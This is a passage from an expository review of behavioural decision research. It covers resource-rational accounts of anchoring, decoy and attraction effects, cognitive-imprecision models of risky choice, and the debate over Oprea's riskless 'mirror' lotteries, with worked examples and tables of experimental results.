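- λ (lambda) is what a unit of those resources would be worth per unit of time if she used it for something else.

E(…) is an average over what might happen, given the environment, what the person can observe and what she already believes. In the simplest case, the cost is the product of t_h, ρ and λ. If a method takes someone's full attention for ten seconds, and her attention is worth $18 an hour elsewhere, using it costs her 5 cents.

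This formula assumes that the true environment is known. Since nobody has experienced every situation, Lieder and Griffiths also give a version that averages over the possible environments, given the information a person has acquired through evolution and experience.

Like Stigler's, the formula subtracts a cost from a benefit, but it includes the cost of thinking as well as the cost of gathering information. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to have acquired good methods through evolution, development and learning, rather than by solving the formula in their heads. These processes have limits too, so on this view people's methods will only approximate the best ones.

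Satisficing can be the best method by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths imagine someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five. They cite Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2011), who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information is costly. Satisficing will be wasteful or careless for other problems.

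### From the formula to a prediction

To use the formula, researchers need to know which methods a mind can run and what they cost. Lieder and Griffiths recommend five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of thinking solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of methods the mind might use to approximate that solution, with the cost of each and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Work out which method offers the best trade-off.
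4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The second and fifth steps give researchers a lot of freedom, because they can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting how much time and effort they assume thinking takes. The method is most convincing when it predicts something new. In 2017, Lieder and his colleagues used it to predict how people choose between bets whose payoffs are hidden until they click on them. A computer searched for the best strategy when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. It found that people should uncover only the payoffs for the most likely outcome, stop at the first one that is high enough, and take that bet. Nobody had described this strategy before, and a later experiment found that people use it for the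 kind of problem where it is bounded-optimal.

### How many samples to take

Suppose someone is choosing between two options, and the better one is worth $1 more to her. She imagines different ways things might turn out and notes which option does better in each. Each of these mental samples favours the better option with probability 0.7, independently of the others. She takes an odd number of samples and chooses the option that most of them favour.

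With one sample, she chooses correctly 70% of the time. With three, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, for a total of 0.784. The table shows her accuracy with up to seven samples and how much of the dollar she can expect to gain after paying for them.

| Samples | Chance of choosing the better option | Net gain at 5 cents a sample | Net gain at 2 cents a sample |
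|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 65.0 cents | 68.0 cents |
| 3 | 0.784 | 63.4 cents | 72.4 cents |
| 5 | 0.837 | 58.7 cents | 73.7 cents |
| 7 | 0.874 | 52.4 cents | 73.4 cents |

If samples cost 5 cents each, she should take only one, because two more would cost 10 cents and the added accuracy would be worth only 8.4. If they cost 2 cents each, she should take five. If she follows this advice when samples cost 5 cents, she will choose the worse option 30% of the time and often contradict herself when she faces the same choice again, even though her preference is fixed and she is using the best available method.

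The best number of samples depends only on the ratio of the cost per sample to the stakes. If samples still cost 5 cents but the better option is worth $2.50 more, five samples are best again. A resource-rational person should therefore think more and choose more consistently when the stakes are higher. Someone whose mistakes come from a misunderstanding or a fixed habit wouldn't necessarily improve.

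Some evidence supports this prediction. When people repeatedly guess which of two options will pay off, they tend to choose each about as often as it pays. If one pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, this *probability matching* is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always choosing the first would be right 70%. Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) showed that deciding based on a single sample produces matching. They calculated that one sample is best when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining the action. Lieder and Griffiths point to earlier experiments in which people moved gradually from matching towards always choosing the better option as the payments rose.

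The theory predicts the right direction, but this is fairly weak support for it. Once people notice which option gives a reward more often, always choosing it takes no thought. Matching saves effort only if people decide by drawing samples, which the theory assumes.

### Anchoring as a resource-rational process

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the well-known anchoring bias in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. People then gave higher estimates of the percentage when the wheel had stopped on a higher number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from an initial number, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

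Whether an adjustment is too small depends on how much more time and effort a larger one would take. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, started from a statistical sampling method that begins at an arbitrary value and moves in small random steps. Statisticians usually discard the early results because these still depend on the starting value. A mind that used such a method and stopped early would give answers biased towards its starting value.

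*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) developed this into a model of estimation. A person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate, and is more likely to accept it if the new value seems more plausible than the old one. After enough steps, her estimate is right on average and no longer depends on the anchor. But each step takes time, so she uses the number of steps that best balances time against expected error, and that number is very small. In earlier models, people stopped as soon as the estimate seemed plausible enough, which is a form of satisficing.

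A simplified version shows why stopping early can be sensible. Suppose someone's anchor is 10 minutes off, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and she loses 10 points for each minute of error. The first step saves her 20 points, the second 16, the third 12.8, the fourth 10.2 and the fifth 8.2. If she also loses 10 points for each step she takes, she should stop after four, with about 4 minutes of error left. If she loses 15 points per step, she should stop after two, with more than 6 minutes left.

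*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) tested whether people respond to these costs. Online participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures. Everyone did the task under four conditions, which combined a time penalty of either zero or 30 points per second with an error penalty of either zero or 10 points per unit.

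In the first experiment, 24 participants (after exclusions) received no anchor and earned one cent for a perfect score of 100 points on a prediction. In the second, 43 participants earned more per point. Before each prediction, they judged whether the commuter would leave before or after a time set 3 minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first bus or the second. To measure adjustment, Lieder and colleagues calculated how much the average prediction rose for each extra minute of actual delay. A rise of 0.4 minutes, for example, counted as adjusting 40% of the way from the anchor to the right answer.

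| Cost of time | Cost of error | Adjustment, no anchor supplied | Adjustment, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly, and all four effects were statistically significant. The result for supplied anchors is more surprising because most earlier experiments had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce this kind of anchoring.

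The percentages are harder to interpret. Delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would predict too early on days when the bus was unusually late, and would score below 100%. The supplied anchors also had much less influence than the percentages imply. In the researchers' example timetable, the two buses are 20 minutes apart. People who started from these anchors and covered 30% of the distance should have given average predictions about 14 minutes apart, but the averages were 12.1 and 10.0 minutes, a gap of only 2.1 minutes. So the experiments are good evidence that people put more thought into a forecast when doing so is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they do it by adjusting from an anchor.

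They do not show that people chose the best amount of thought either. When people lost points for taking time but not for errors, they could have earned the most points by clicking at once without thinking, yet their predictions still followed the actual delays to some extent. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only two levels of each penalty, people might simply have switched between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

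### Anchoring on the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic also explained the overpricing of $-bets by anchoring on the prize. To the person with square-root utility, the 0.97 chance of $4 is worth $3.76 and the 0.31 chance of $16 is worth $1.54. If she starts from each prize and adjusts 60% of the way to the bet's value to her, she will price the P-bet at $3.86 and the $-bet at $7.32. She will still choose the P-bet in a direct comparison, which is a bid-choice reversal.

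Limited thinking time could justify part of this error. In the earlier BDM example, asking $1 too much cost only 5 cents on average, which may not be worth another moment's thought. But the loss grows with the square of the error, so asking $4 too much would cost 80 cents. Accepting that loss to save a few seconds is much harder to justify.

Another difficulty is that Loomes and Pogrebna's participants overpriced the $-bet even though their slider always started at zero. If they were anchoring on a number, it was the prize rather than the slider's position. The trade-off between time and error can explain why people stop adjusting early, but not why they would start from the prize, which is a poor first guess for a bet that usually pays nothing.

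If overpricing comes from saving effort, it should shrink when pricing mistakes cost more and the bets stay the same. Grether and Plott's real payments did not reduce it, but their experiment was not a strong test because small errors cost participants so little under BDM. Reversals fell when Chu and Chu traded against their participants, which fits the prediction better, but the participants may also have learned from the trades that their prices were too high.

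## Why a third option can change the choice between two

In a bid-choice reversal, two ways of asking about the same bets produce different preference orders. In a context reversal, the question stays the same, but adding a third option changes which of the first two a person prefers. Take two bets with almost the same expected value ($9.96 and $10.05):

- a 0.83 chance of $12, otherwise nothing (the $12 bet)
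- a 0.67 chance of $15, otherwise nothing (the $15 bet)

A third bet can affect the choice between them in several ways:

- *The attraction effect.* Add a 0.62 chance of $13, which is worse than the $15 bet in both respects but has a larger prize than the $12 bet. Few people take it, but more people now choose the $15 bet.
- *The compromise effect.* Add a 0.50 chance of $20. The $15 bet is now in the middle on both probability and prize, and it gains on the $12 bet.
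- *The similarity effect.* Add a 0.66 chance of $15.20. It takes choices mainly from the $15 bet, which then loses ground to the $12 bet.

Researchers call the added option a decoy. In the attraction effect, the target is the option that beats the decoy in every respect, and the competitor is the other original option.

The similarity effect can occur without anyone changing her mind. If half of a group prefers the $12 bet and the other half likes the $15 bet and its near-twin about equally, the twin will take choices only from the $15 bet. The attraction effect is harder to explain because it violates *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. This condition holds as long as a person picks her favourite each time, even if her tastes vary from day to day.

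### The original experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered the attraction effect: people choose an option more often when a decoy is added that is worse than that option but not worse than the other. They asked 153 business students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a film and a television set, each described by two features, such as price and quality. Students chose one of the cars 44% of the time without a decoy and 66% of the time with a decoy that was worse than it.

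Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The effect was much weaker in this comparison, perhaps because the students remembered their earlier answers. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) give an overall rise of nine percentage points for these 93 students, which is hard to reconcile with the three-point difference that Huber and his colleagues reported.

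The psychologist Douglas Wedell used the $12 and $15 bets, along with other pairs, in experiments published in 1991. Each participant saw every pair twice, with a different decoy each time. For these two bets, one decoy was a 0.62 chance of $13, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the $15 bet. The other was a 0.78 chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the $12 bet. In about 20% of cases, people chose the target, the bet that was better than the decoy in both respects, both times, so they switched bets when the decoy changed.

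Some people will switch by accident, so it is useful to compare switchers with people who chose the competitor both times. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, calculated that about three quarters of the switches in Wedell's experiments favoured the target, compared with 45% when the decoy was worse than both bets.

Hao and Lewis repeated the experiment with 150 students. The target's share of the switches was 66% when the decoy was worse than the target on only one feature, and 57% when it was worse on both features, which is too close to half to be clear evidence of an effect. The raw rate of target reversals is misleading because it was between 17% and 23% for the various decoys, but also 17% for the control decoy that was worse than both bets.

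### Where the effect disappears

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing options with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number, and did not find the effect in any. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. When the choice also included a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, although this fall was not quite statistically significant.

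They then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one feature. They showed the chance of winning a bet as either a number or the shaded part of a wheel, and the picture quality of a television as either a rating or a photograph.

| Options | Target's share with numbers, without → with decoy | Target's share with pictures, without → with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with prizes of $197 and $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
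| Bets with prizes of $12 and $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

A repeat of the television study with about 4,000 internet users again found an attraction effect with numbers and none with photographs. It did not reproduce the fall in the last row.

If the effect occurs only when options are described with numbers, we can learn little from it about shoppers, who usually look at a television's picture instead of reading a score for it. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several well-known demonstrations that had used more realistic products.

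But pictures do not always remove the effect. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found it when they showed probabilities and prizes as coloured squares in a grid. They also found a small effect when people judged which of three rectangles was largest, but only for some differences in size. The effect seems to be real when options are described by numbers but unreliable otherwise.

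### Choosing well with imprecise estimates

Many explanations treat the attraction effect as a side effect of how people compare things. For instance, a decoy with a very low prize may stretch the range of prizes, so that the competitor's larger prize looks less impressive. Howes and colleagues ask instead what a person should choose if she wants the highest expected value but cannot calculate it exactly. Their model has five steps:

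1. She has a general sense of what bets are like. When Howes and colleagues applied the model to Wedell's experiments, they assumed that all probabilities were equally common and that prizes centred on about $20.
2. She estimates the value of each bet from its probability and prize, with some random error.
3. She compares the bets one feature at a time. For each pair, she notes which has the higher probability and which has the larger prize, or that they are about equal. She may occasionally get this wrong too.
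4. For each bet, she works out its average expected value across all the situations in which she would have made the same observations.
5. She chooses the bet with the highest average.

In symbols, she chooses the bet i that maximises

E(pᵢ × vᵢ | M, R)

where pᵢ is its probability, vᵢ is its prize, M is her set of rough estimates and R is her set of comparisons.

The comparisons are useful because they are easier than the calculation. Most people can see immediately that $15 is more than $13, but they need longer to multiply 0.67 by 15. Unlike resource rationality, the model takes a person's errors as given and does not account for the time or effort of further thought.

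Howes and colleagues needed up to 50 billion simulated choices to work out the averages in step 4, and they do not claim that people do anything similar. They say that cruder ways of combining estimates with comparisons would also produce reversals. This makes the model more plausible, but it also means that context reversals are not evidence that people maximise expected value, as Howes and colleagues conclude, since someone who combined the same information rather badly would make them too.

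### What the decoy reveals

A simplified version of the model shows why the decoy carries information. Suppose the values of three options, A, B and D, are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Before a person knows anything about them, B has a 1/2 chance of being better than A. She then learns that B is better than D. Of the six equally likely orders, three remain (from best to worst):

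- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is better than A in two of the three remaining rankings, so the probability that B is better than A has risen to 2/3. Knowing that B is better than one option makes it more likely that B is a good option, and so more likely that it is also better than A.

In the full model, she compares the options' features instead of learning directly which option is better. Suppose probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, prizes between $0 and $30, and the two are unrelated. On average, the highest of three random draws is three quarters of the way up its range, the middle draw halfway up and the lowest a quarter of the way up.

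If the decoy is the 0.62 chance of $13, the $15 bet has the largest prize and the middle probability, so a person who knew only the rankings should expect it to be worth 0.5 × $22.50, or $11.25. The $12 bet has the highest probability but the smallest prize, so she should expect it to be worth 0.75 × $7.50, or $5.63. If the decoy is the 0.78 chance of $10 instead, the two values swap. With no decoy, she should expect each bet to be worth $6.67.

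The same arithmetic gives a compromise effect. When the 0.50 chance of $20 is among the options, the $15 bet is in the middle on both features. Its expected worth is 0.5 × $15, or $7.50, compared with $5.63 for each of the other two bets.

She also has her rough estimates, of course. Suppose they make the $12 bet 60% likely to be the better one, so the odds in favour of the $15 bet are 2 to 3. In the simplified version, a decoy that loses to the $15 bet doubles those odds to 4 to 3, and she switches. If her estimates had made the $12 bet 90% likely to be better, the odds would rise only from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and she would stay with it. (This treats the estimates and the decoy as independent evidence, which is only approximately right.)

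Throughout, she wants the same thing, which is the bet worth more money. The decoy changes her estimate of which bet that is.

### How well the model fits

The model predicts an attraction effect for each type of decoy that produced one in Wedell's experiments, and no effect for the decoy that was worse than both bets. After adjusting three parameters, Howes and colleagues matched his results to within 1.2 percentage points on average. When they fitted the model only to the switches that favoured the competitor, it still predicted the right pattern but overestimated the size of the attraction effect.

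It also predicts a similarity effect, because a similar third bet takes some of the choices that would have gone to the bet it resembles. If a person's estimates contain no error, the model predicts no attraction effect. This might explain the Kool-Aid result, since someone who has just tasted two drinks needs little indirect evidence about which she prefers. People who looked at probability wheels may have had trouble seeing that one bet was worse than another. These explanations are speculative because Howes and colleagues did not test them.

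Time pressure weakens the attraction and compromise effects. The psychologist Jonathan Pettibone found this in 2012 when he gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to view the options. His result counts against the idea that these effects are hasty mistakes that people would correct with a few more seconds. The model by Howes and colleagues fits his data well, but only because they assume that hurrying makes people worse at comparing features. If they assumed instead that hurrying mainly makes people's estimates less accurate, the model would predict a stronger attraction effect under time pressure.

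The evidence on *phantom decoys* is more troublesome. A phantom decoy, D, is better than the target, B, but unavailable, like a sold-out product. The reasoning about six orders implies that learning D is better than B lowers the chance that B is better than A to 1/3, so people should choose B less often. Alireza Soltani and colleagues found in 2012 that people did so when choosing between gambles, one of which disappeared just before they chose.

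In 2007, Pettibone and Wedell found the opposite with consumer products. In their first experiment, phantom decoys made the target more popular in four of five conditions. In their second, only 27 of the 262 participants showed the pattern the model predicts, while 79 clearly showed the reverse.

The phantom's effect may depend on when people discover that it is unavailable. Daniele Scarpi and Gabriele Pizzi reported in 2013 that the phantom helped the target if people knew beforehand that they could not have it, but hurt the target if they found out after trying to choose it. Howes and colleagues admit that their model cannot easily produce this difference. This is a serious gap, because in both cases people have seen that something beats the target.

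### When one option is worth more

In most experiments on the attraction effect, the two main options have about the same expected value, so people lose almost nothing on average by switching between them. Farmer and colleagues varied the difference in expected value. In the version with written descriptions, 52 students made 256 choices each, and the researchers excluded ten who often picked decoys. One pair was a 0.12 chance of 83 points and a 0.29 chance of 42 points. The second bet's expected value is about 20% higher, but people chose each bet more often when the decoy was designed to favour it.

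The effect shrank as the difference in value between the two bets grew, and disappeared when one was worth four times as much as the other. When one was worth twice as much, the effect was statistically significant only after the exclusions. In an earlier experiment with coloured squares and a time limit, the effect was present with a difference of 3 points but not with 6 or 9.

A decoy can therefore lead people to choose the less valuable option. In Howes's model, using comparisons is still worthwhile despite these mistakes. Someone with imprecise estimates will sometimes be wrong whatever she does, and in the simulations, people who also used comparisons earned more on average than those who relied on their estimates alone. The model also explains why the effect fades when two bets are very unequal, because even a rough estimate can then show which is better. But Farmer and colleagues paid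 participants a fixed £7 or gave them course credit, so mistakes didn't reduce what they received, and larger payments might have led to fewer mistakes.

### Differences between people

To call an option a decoy, an experimenter has to assume how people rank its features. This assumption is safe for money and probabilities but less safe for the ethical choices that Hao and Lewis studied. In one scenario, participants decided which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. Two of the prisoners had robbed a child, the first to help his own sick child and the second to help a sick parent. Most people find the first motive more forgivable, which makes the second prisoner the decoy. But for someone who ranks the motives the other way, the second prisoner is the target.

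The attraction effect varied a lot between scenarios. When people chose between cheaper boots and better treatment for the workers who made them, only about a quarter of the switches favoured the target. In a later experiment with larger price differences and other changes to the design, more than 80% did. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 people whose rankings came from a survey of 57 students, and found that differences in rankings explained part of the variation. The intended target is sometimes not the target for the person choosing, so an average can hide or exaggerate the effect.

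Hao and Lewis also compared individuals in their repeat of Wedell's experiment, and found that people who more often switched towards the target chose bets with slightly higher expected values. They take this as support for the view that reversals come from good use of limited abilities, but the support is weak. The two main bets in each question were worth about the same, so people lost value mainly by picking a decoy. A pair of answers that included a decoy could not count as a reversal, so some of this relationship was built into the scoring. The analysis was also exploratory, and the relationship did not appear in a matching experiment about rescuing people after a hurricane.

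### Decoys that someone has planted

The argument that a decoy carries information assumes that it is an independent draw, like the other options, but an experimenter's decoy is not. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to add a slightly worse copy of A or of B. The chance that the copy will be of B is 1/2 whether or not B is better than A, so seeing it should leave the probability that B is better at 1/2. If a shop puts an inferior product beside the one with the highest profit margin, the inference will mislead people into buying the high-margin product whether or not it is better.

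Farmer and colleagues answer that behaviour can look irrational in a particular choice and still be rational given a person's limitations and the environments she usually faces. If most of the options she meets were not put there to influence her, favouring options that beat another one on offer may serve her well overall, even though an experimenter can exploit the habit.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on facts about ordinary environments that the simulations do not provide. Howes and colleagues based their range of prizes on Wedell's gambles, not on everyday choices, although they also found reversals with other ranges. They also assumed that probabilities and prizes were unrelated, whereas in practice larger prizes often come with smaller chances. The predicted effect persisted when the two had a fairly strong negative correlation, but shrank rapidly once the correlation became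 stronger than about −0.9. With a perfect negative correlation, every option was worth the same, and the effect reversed.

A more direct test would be to tell participants that a coin toss had determined which option the decoy resembled. If they still favoured the target, they would be making a mistake in that experiment, even though the habit might be a good one in general. Hao and Lewis did something a little like this when they told some participants that certain scenarios would contain an option clearly worse than another. The explanation made no difference, but it did not tell people that the decoy's position was uninformative.

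## Noise and complexity as causes of anomalies in risky choice

Howes and colleagues explained decoy effects by assuming that people have only a rough idea of what each option is worth. Other researchers have used a similar assumption to explain why people overprice $-bets, turn down small favourable gambles and seem to misweigh probabilities. In these models of *cognitive imprecision*, a person who sees a 31% chance of $16 gets a noisy impression of its value, then corrects it using what she expects bets to be worth in general.

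### Correcting a noisy impression

Call the impression the signal, and her expectations before she looked at the bet the prior. If the values of bets and the errors in her impressions both follow normal distributions, her best estimate is

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior mean

The weight w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, so it falls as the noise rises. Suppose bets are worth $5 to her on average, with a standard deviation of $3. If the errors in her impressions have a standard deviation of $1, then w is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of $3, w is 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5.

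The correction makes her more accurate. In the noisier case, it reduces her typical error from $3 to about $2.12. But it also makes her overvalue bets worth less than $5 and undervalue bets worth more.

Suppose a P-bet is worth $3.90 to her and a $-bet is worth $3.50. The P-bet is nearly as simple as a sure sum, so she reads it precisely, with w = 0.9. The $-bet is harder to value, so w = 0.5. On average, her prices will be:

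- P-bet: 0.9 × $3.90 + 0.1 × $5 = $4.01
- $-bet: 0.5 × $3.50 + 0.5 × $5 = $4.25

She puts the higher price on the bet that is worth less to her, although she has made the best use of her information.

### Caution over small sums

Imprecision might also explain why people avoid small risks, which expected utility theory has trouble explaining. Suppose someone has $100,000 and gains the same utility from each doubling of her wealth. She is offered a coin toss that would win her $11 or lose her $10. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, and the diminishing value of money reduces its worth to her by only about a twentieth of a cent. If she turns it down, her utility for money is not a plausible reason.

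Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people are cautious about small bets because they perceive the amounts imprecisely. In a simplified example, a person expects amounts of about $10, and she estimates each amount by giving a weight of 0.8 to her noisy perception of it and 0.2 to this expectation. On average she estimates a sure $10 correctly, but she estimates a $22 prize as $19.60. An even chance of winning $22 then seems to be worth $9.80, so she takes the sure $10, although the bet is worth $11 on average.

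Khaw and colleagues based their model of the noise on research into how people perceive numbers, and tested it against people's choices in a laboratory experiment. They describe people's caution about small bets as a perceptual bias, but one that results from the best decision rule for someone who perceives the bets imprecisely. If they are right, we can infer little about how much a person dislikes risk from her refusal of a small bet.

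### Why direct choice can favour the P-bet

The formula explains the prices of the two bets but not yet the reversal. If the person compared the same two estimates when choosing, she would usually take the $-bet, and her choices would match her prices.

One way to fix this is to assume she judges the difference in value between the bets in a direct choice, instead of valuing each one separately. The true difference is 40 cents in favour of the P-bet. Before looking at the bets, she has no reason to think either is better, so the prior mean of the difference is zero. Even if w is only 0.2, her estimate of the difference will average 8 cents in favour of the P-bet. Noise will make her choose the worse bet more often, but never more than half the time.

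The economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang make an assumption of this kind in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. In their model, each comparison gives a person a noisy signal about which of two options is better, but not by how much. They also specify what makes a comparison hard. For lotteries, the ease of comparison rises with the ratio

|EU(x) − EU(y)| / d(x, y)

where d measures how differently the two lotteries spread their payoffs. To calculate d, sort each lottery's outcomes from worst to best, line them up and add up the gaps in utility, ignoring which lottery is ahead.

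For example, two of their bets are each worth more on average than a sure $4, counting utility in dollars. The P-bet is a 94% chance of $4.75 and the $-bet is a 19% chance of $23.50. Both have an expected value of about $4.47, which is about 47 cents more than the sure amount. We can represent the chances with 100 equally likely tickets.

- With the P-bet, 6 tickets pay $4 less than the sure sum and 94 pay $0.75 more. The gains exceed the losses by $46.50, and all the gaps add up to $94.50. The ratio is 0.49.
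- With the $-bet, 81 tickets pay $4 less and 19 pay $19.50 more. The gains again exceed the losses by $46.50, but the gaps add up to $694.50. The ratio is 0.07.

The $-bet is much harder to compare with money because a small advantage is the net result of large gains and losses. If one option is at least as good on every ticket and better on some, the ratio is 1 and the comparison is as easy as possible.

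Difficulty in comparing options affects pricing because experimenters often have people price a bet by going through a list of sure sums and choosing between each sum and the bet. Someone who cannot tell how the bet compares with any of the sums has no reason to put its value near either end of the list, so on average her price will fall in the middle. If each list runs from zero to the bet's prize, the middle is $11.75 for the $-bet and about $2.38 for the P-bet. Difficulty therefore inflates the price of the $-bet and, if anything, lowers that of the P-bet. When people name a price without a list, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did, this explanation works only if they have a similar range in mind.

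*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) also derives a difference between pricing and choosing. In its model, people's risk attitudes depend more on the size of the stakes when they put a dollar value on a lottery than when they choose between two options.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on nearly 10,000 choice problems from earlier experiments, with over a million decisions. When people faced the same problem twice in a row, they changed their choice about 16% of the time on the easiest comparisons and nearly 30% on the hardest. Hard comparisons tend to be between options of similar value, but difficulty still predicted inconsistency after the researchers controlled for the estimated difference in value. Their model explained 72% of the variation in choice rates between problems, compared with 59% for the 1992 version of prospect theory.

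This is strong evidence that people are less reliable when options involve large trade-offs, but it does not show that noise explains every anomaly. In the paper's standard model, noise never brings the better option's share of choices below half, so it cannot produce the large reversed majorities in Allais's problem.

### Cognitive uncertainty

If noise causes these anomalies, they should be larger when people are less sure of their answers. In 2023 the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber published a study of *cognitive uncertainty*, a person's doubt about whether her decision is the best one for her. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* describes a comprehension check for questions about this doubt. Participants must recognise that the question is about how certain they are of having made their best decision, given their preferences and information, and not how certain they are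 of receiving the money.

Suppose we ask a person to value different chances of winning $25, and she moves each answer 30% of the way towards $12.50 because she is unsure. If she would otherwise give the expected value, she will price a 10% chance at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. She seems to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as people do in prospect theory, but she is only responding too weakly to changes in the probability.

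*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) describes how Enke and Graeber combined measurements of this doubt with experiments that made the tasks more complex. They attributed much of probability weighting, and some errors in forecasting and revising beliefs, to this kind of weak response.

Shubatt and Yang used the same measure in their experiments on preference reversals, with 151 participants for lotteries and 152 for delayed payments. Some participants valued the options in cash. Others named a chance of winning $24 that would be as good as the lottery, or a waiting time for $27.50 that would be as good as the delayed payment.

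| Participants valued | In units of | Higher average value | Uncertainty about the $-bets or long delays, relative to the P-bets or short delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Cash | $-bets | 56% higher |
| Lotteries | A chance of winning $24 | P-bets | 16% lower |
| Delayed payments | Cash today | Long delays | 10% higher |
| Delayed payments | A waiting time for $27.50 | Short delays | 32% lower |

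In every row, people felt less certain about the options they valued more highly, though the 10% difference could easily be due to chance. Scale compatibility, the extra weight people give to attributes measured in the same units as their answer, could also explain why the order of their valuations changed, but not why their uncertainty changed in the same way.

Among participants who priced options in cash, those who reported above-average uncertainty reversed more often, by about 16 percentage points in each experiment. For the lotteries, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link is modest but gives the noise theory some support, though inattentive people might both reverse more and feel less sure without either causing the other.

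In a further experiment with 302 people, participants who priced gambles in cash overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, as usual. Others, who were given a sure sum and asked what chance of a larger prize would be equally good, showed the opposite pattern. If overweighting small probabilities were a fixed feature of a person's attitude to risk, it should not depend on whether she is asked for the sum or the chance.

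### Lotteries without risk

Oprea looked for the same anomalies in tasks with no risk. In a typical task, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version he calls a *deterministic mirror*, they would receive the total contents of the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A person's attitude to risk cannot affect what a mirror is worth to her, so anyone who values this one at $19 is making a mistake that could cost her money.

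The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued a set of 12 lotteries and a set of the 12 matching mirrors, with the two sets in random order. They mostly used lists of sure sums in $1 steps, and had a 20% chance of being paid for one of their answers.

With lotteries, participants showed the *fourfold pattern*, one of the main findings behind prospect theory. They overvalued small chances of winning $25 and undervalued large ones. With losses, they were too keen to avoid a small chance of losing $25 and too willing to accept a large one. The pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries.

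Participants also showed loss aversion in both versions. In one task, they said how large a gain would make up for an equal chance of losing $10, and on average they wanted considerably more than $10. In the mirror version, any gain above $10 guaranteed a profit, but they still wanted more. Across two tasks of this kind, the effect was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries.

People who deviated further from expected value in these directions with mirrors tended to do the same with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). If the anomalies came from attitudes to risk, we would expect participants to show them with lotteries but not with mirrors, but only 14% did. Participants who answered quickly, contradicted themselves or felt less sure of their answers had larger anomalies in both versions.

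Oprea found that using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic was probably not the cause of the anomalies. Replacing the price lists with BDM changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. With 113 students and five times the pay, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and its strength in mirrors fell to 82% of its strength in lotteries. Loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in lotteries.

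He concluded that the anomalies are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are complex, meaning that working out their value properly takes effort. On his view, people may still have real attitudes to risk, but their lottery valuations are an unreliable guide to them. He left open whether avoiding the mistakes is worth the effort.

### Did the participants understand the task?

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed Oprea's results to a confusing design. Before the main tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries pay and four about how mirrors pay, trying again after each mistake. Three quarters of them made at least one mistake. Among those who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its expected value, while the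 median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

Uri Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. The rate was still 12.4% among those who had answered every comprehension question correctly. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. The size of the problem evidently depends on how researchers test for it. Sohn also found that people who avoided this error valued mirrors much closer to their expected value.

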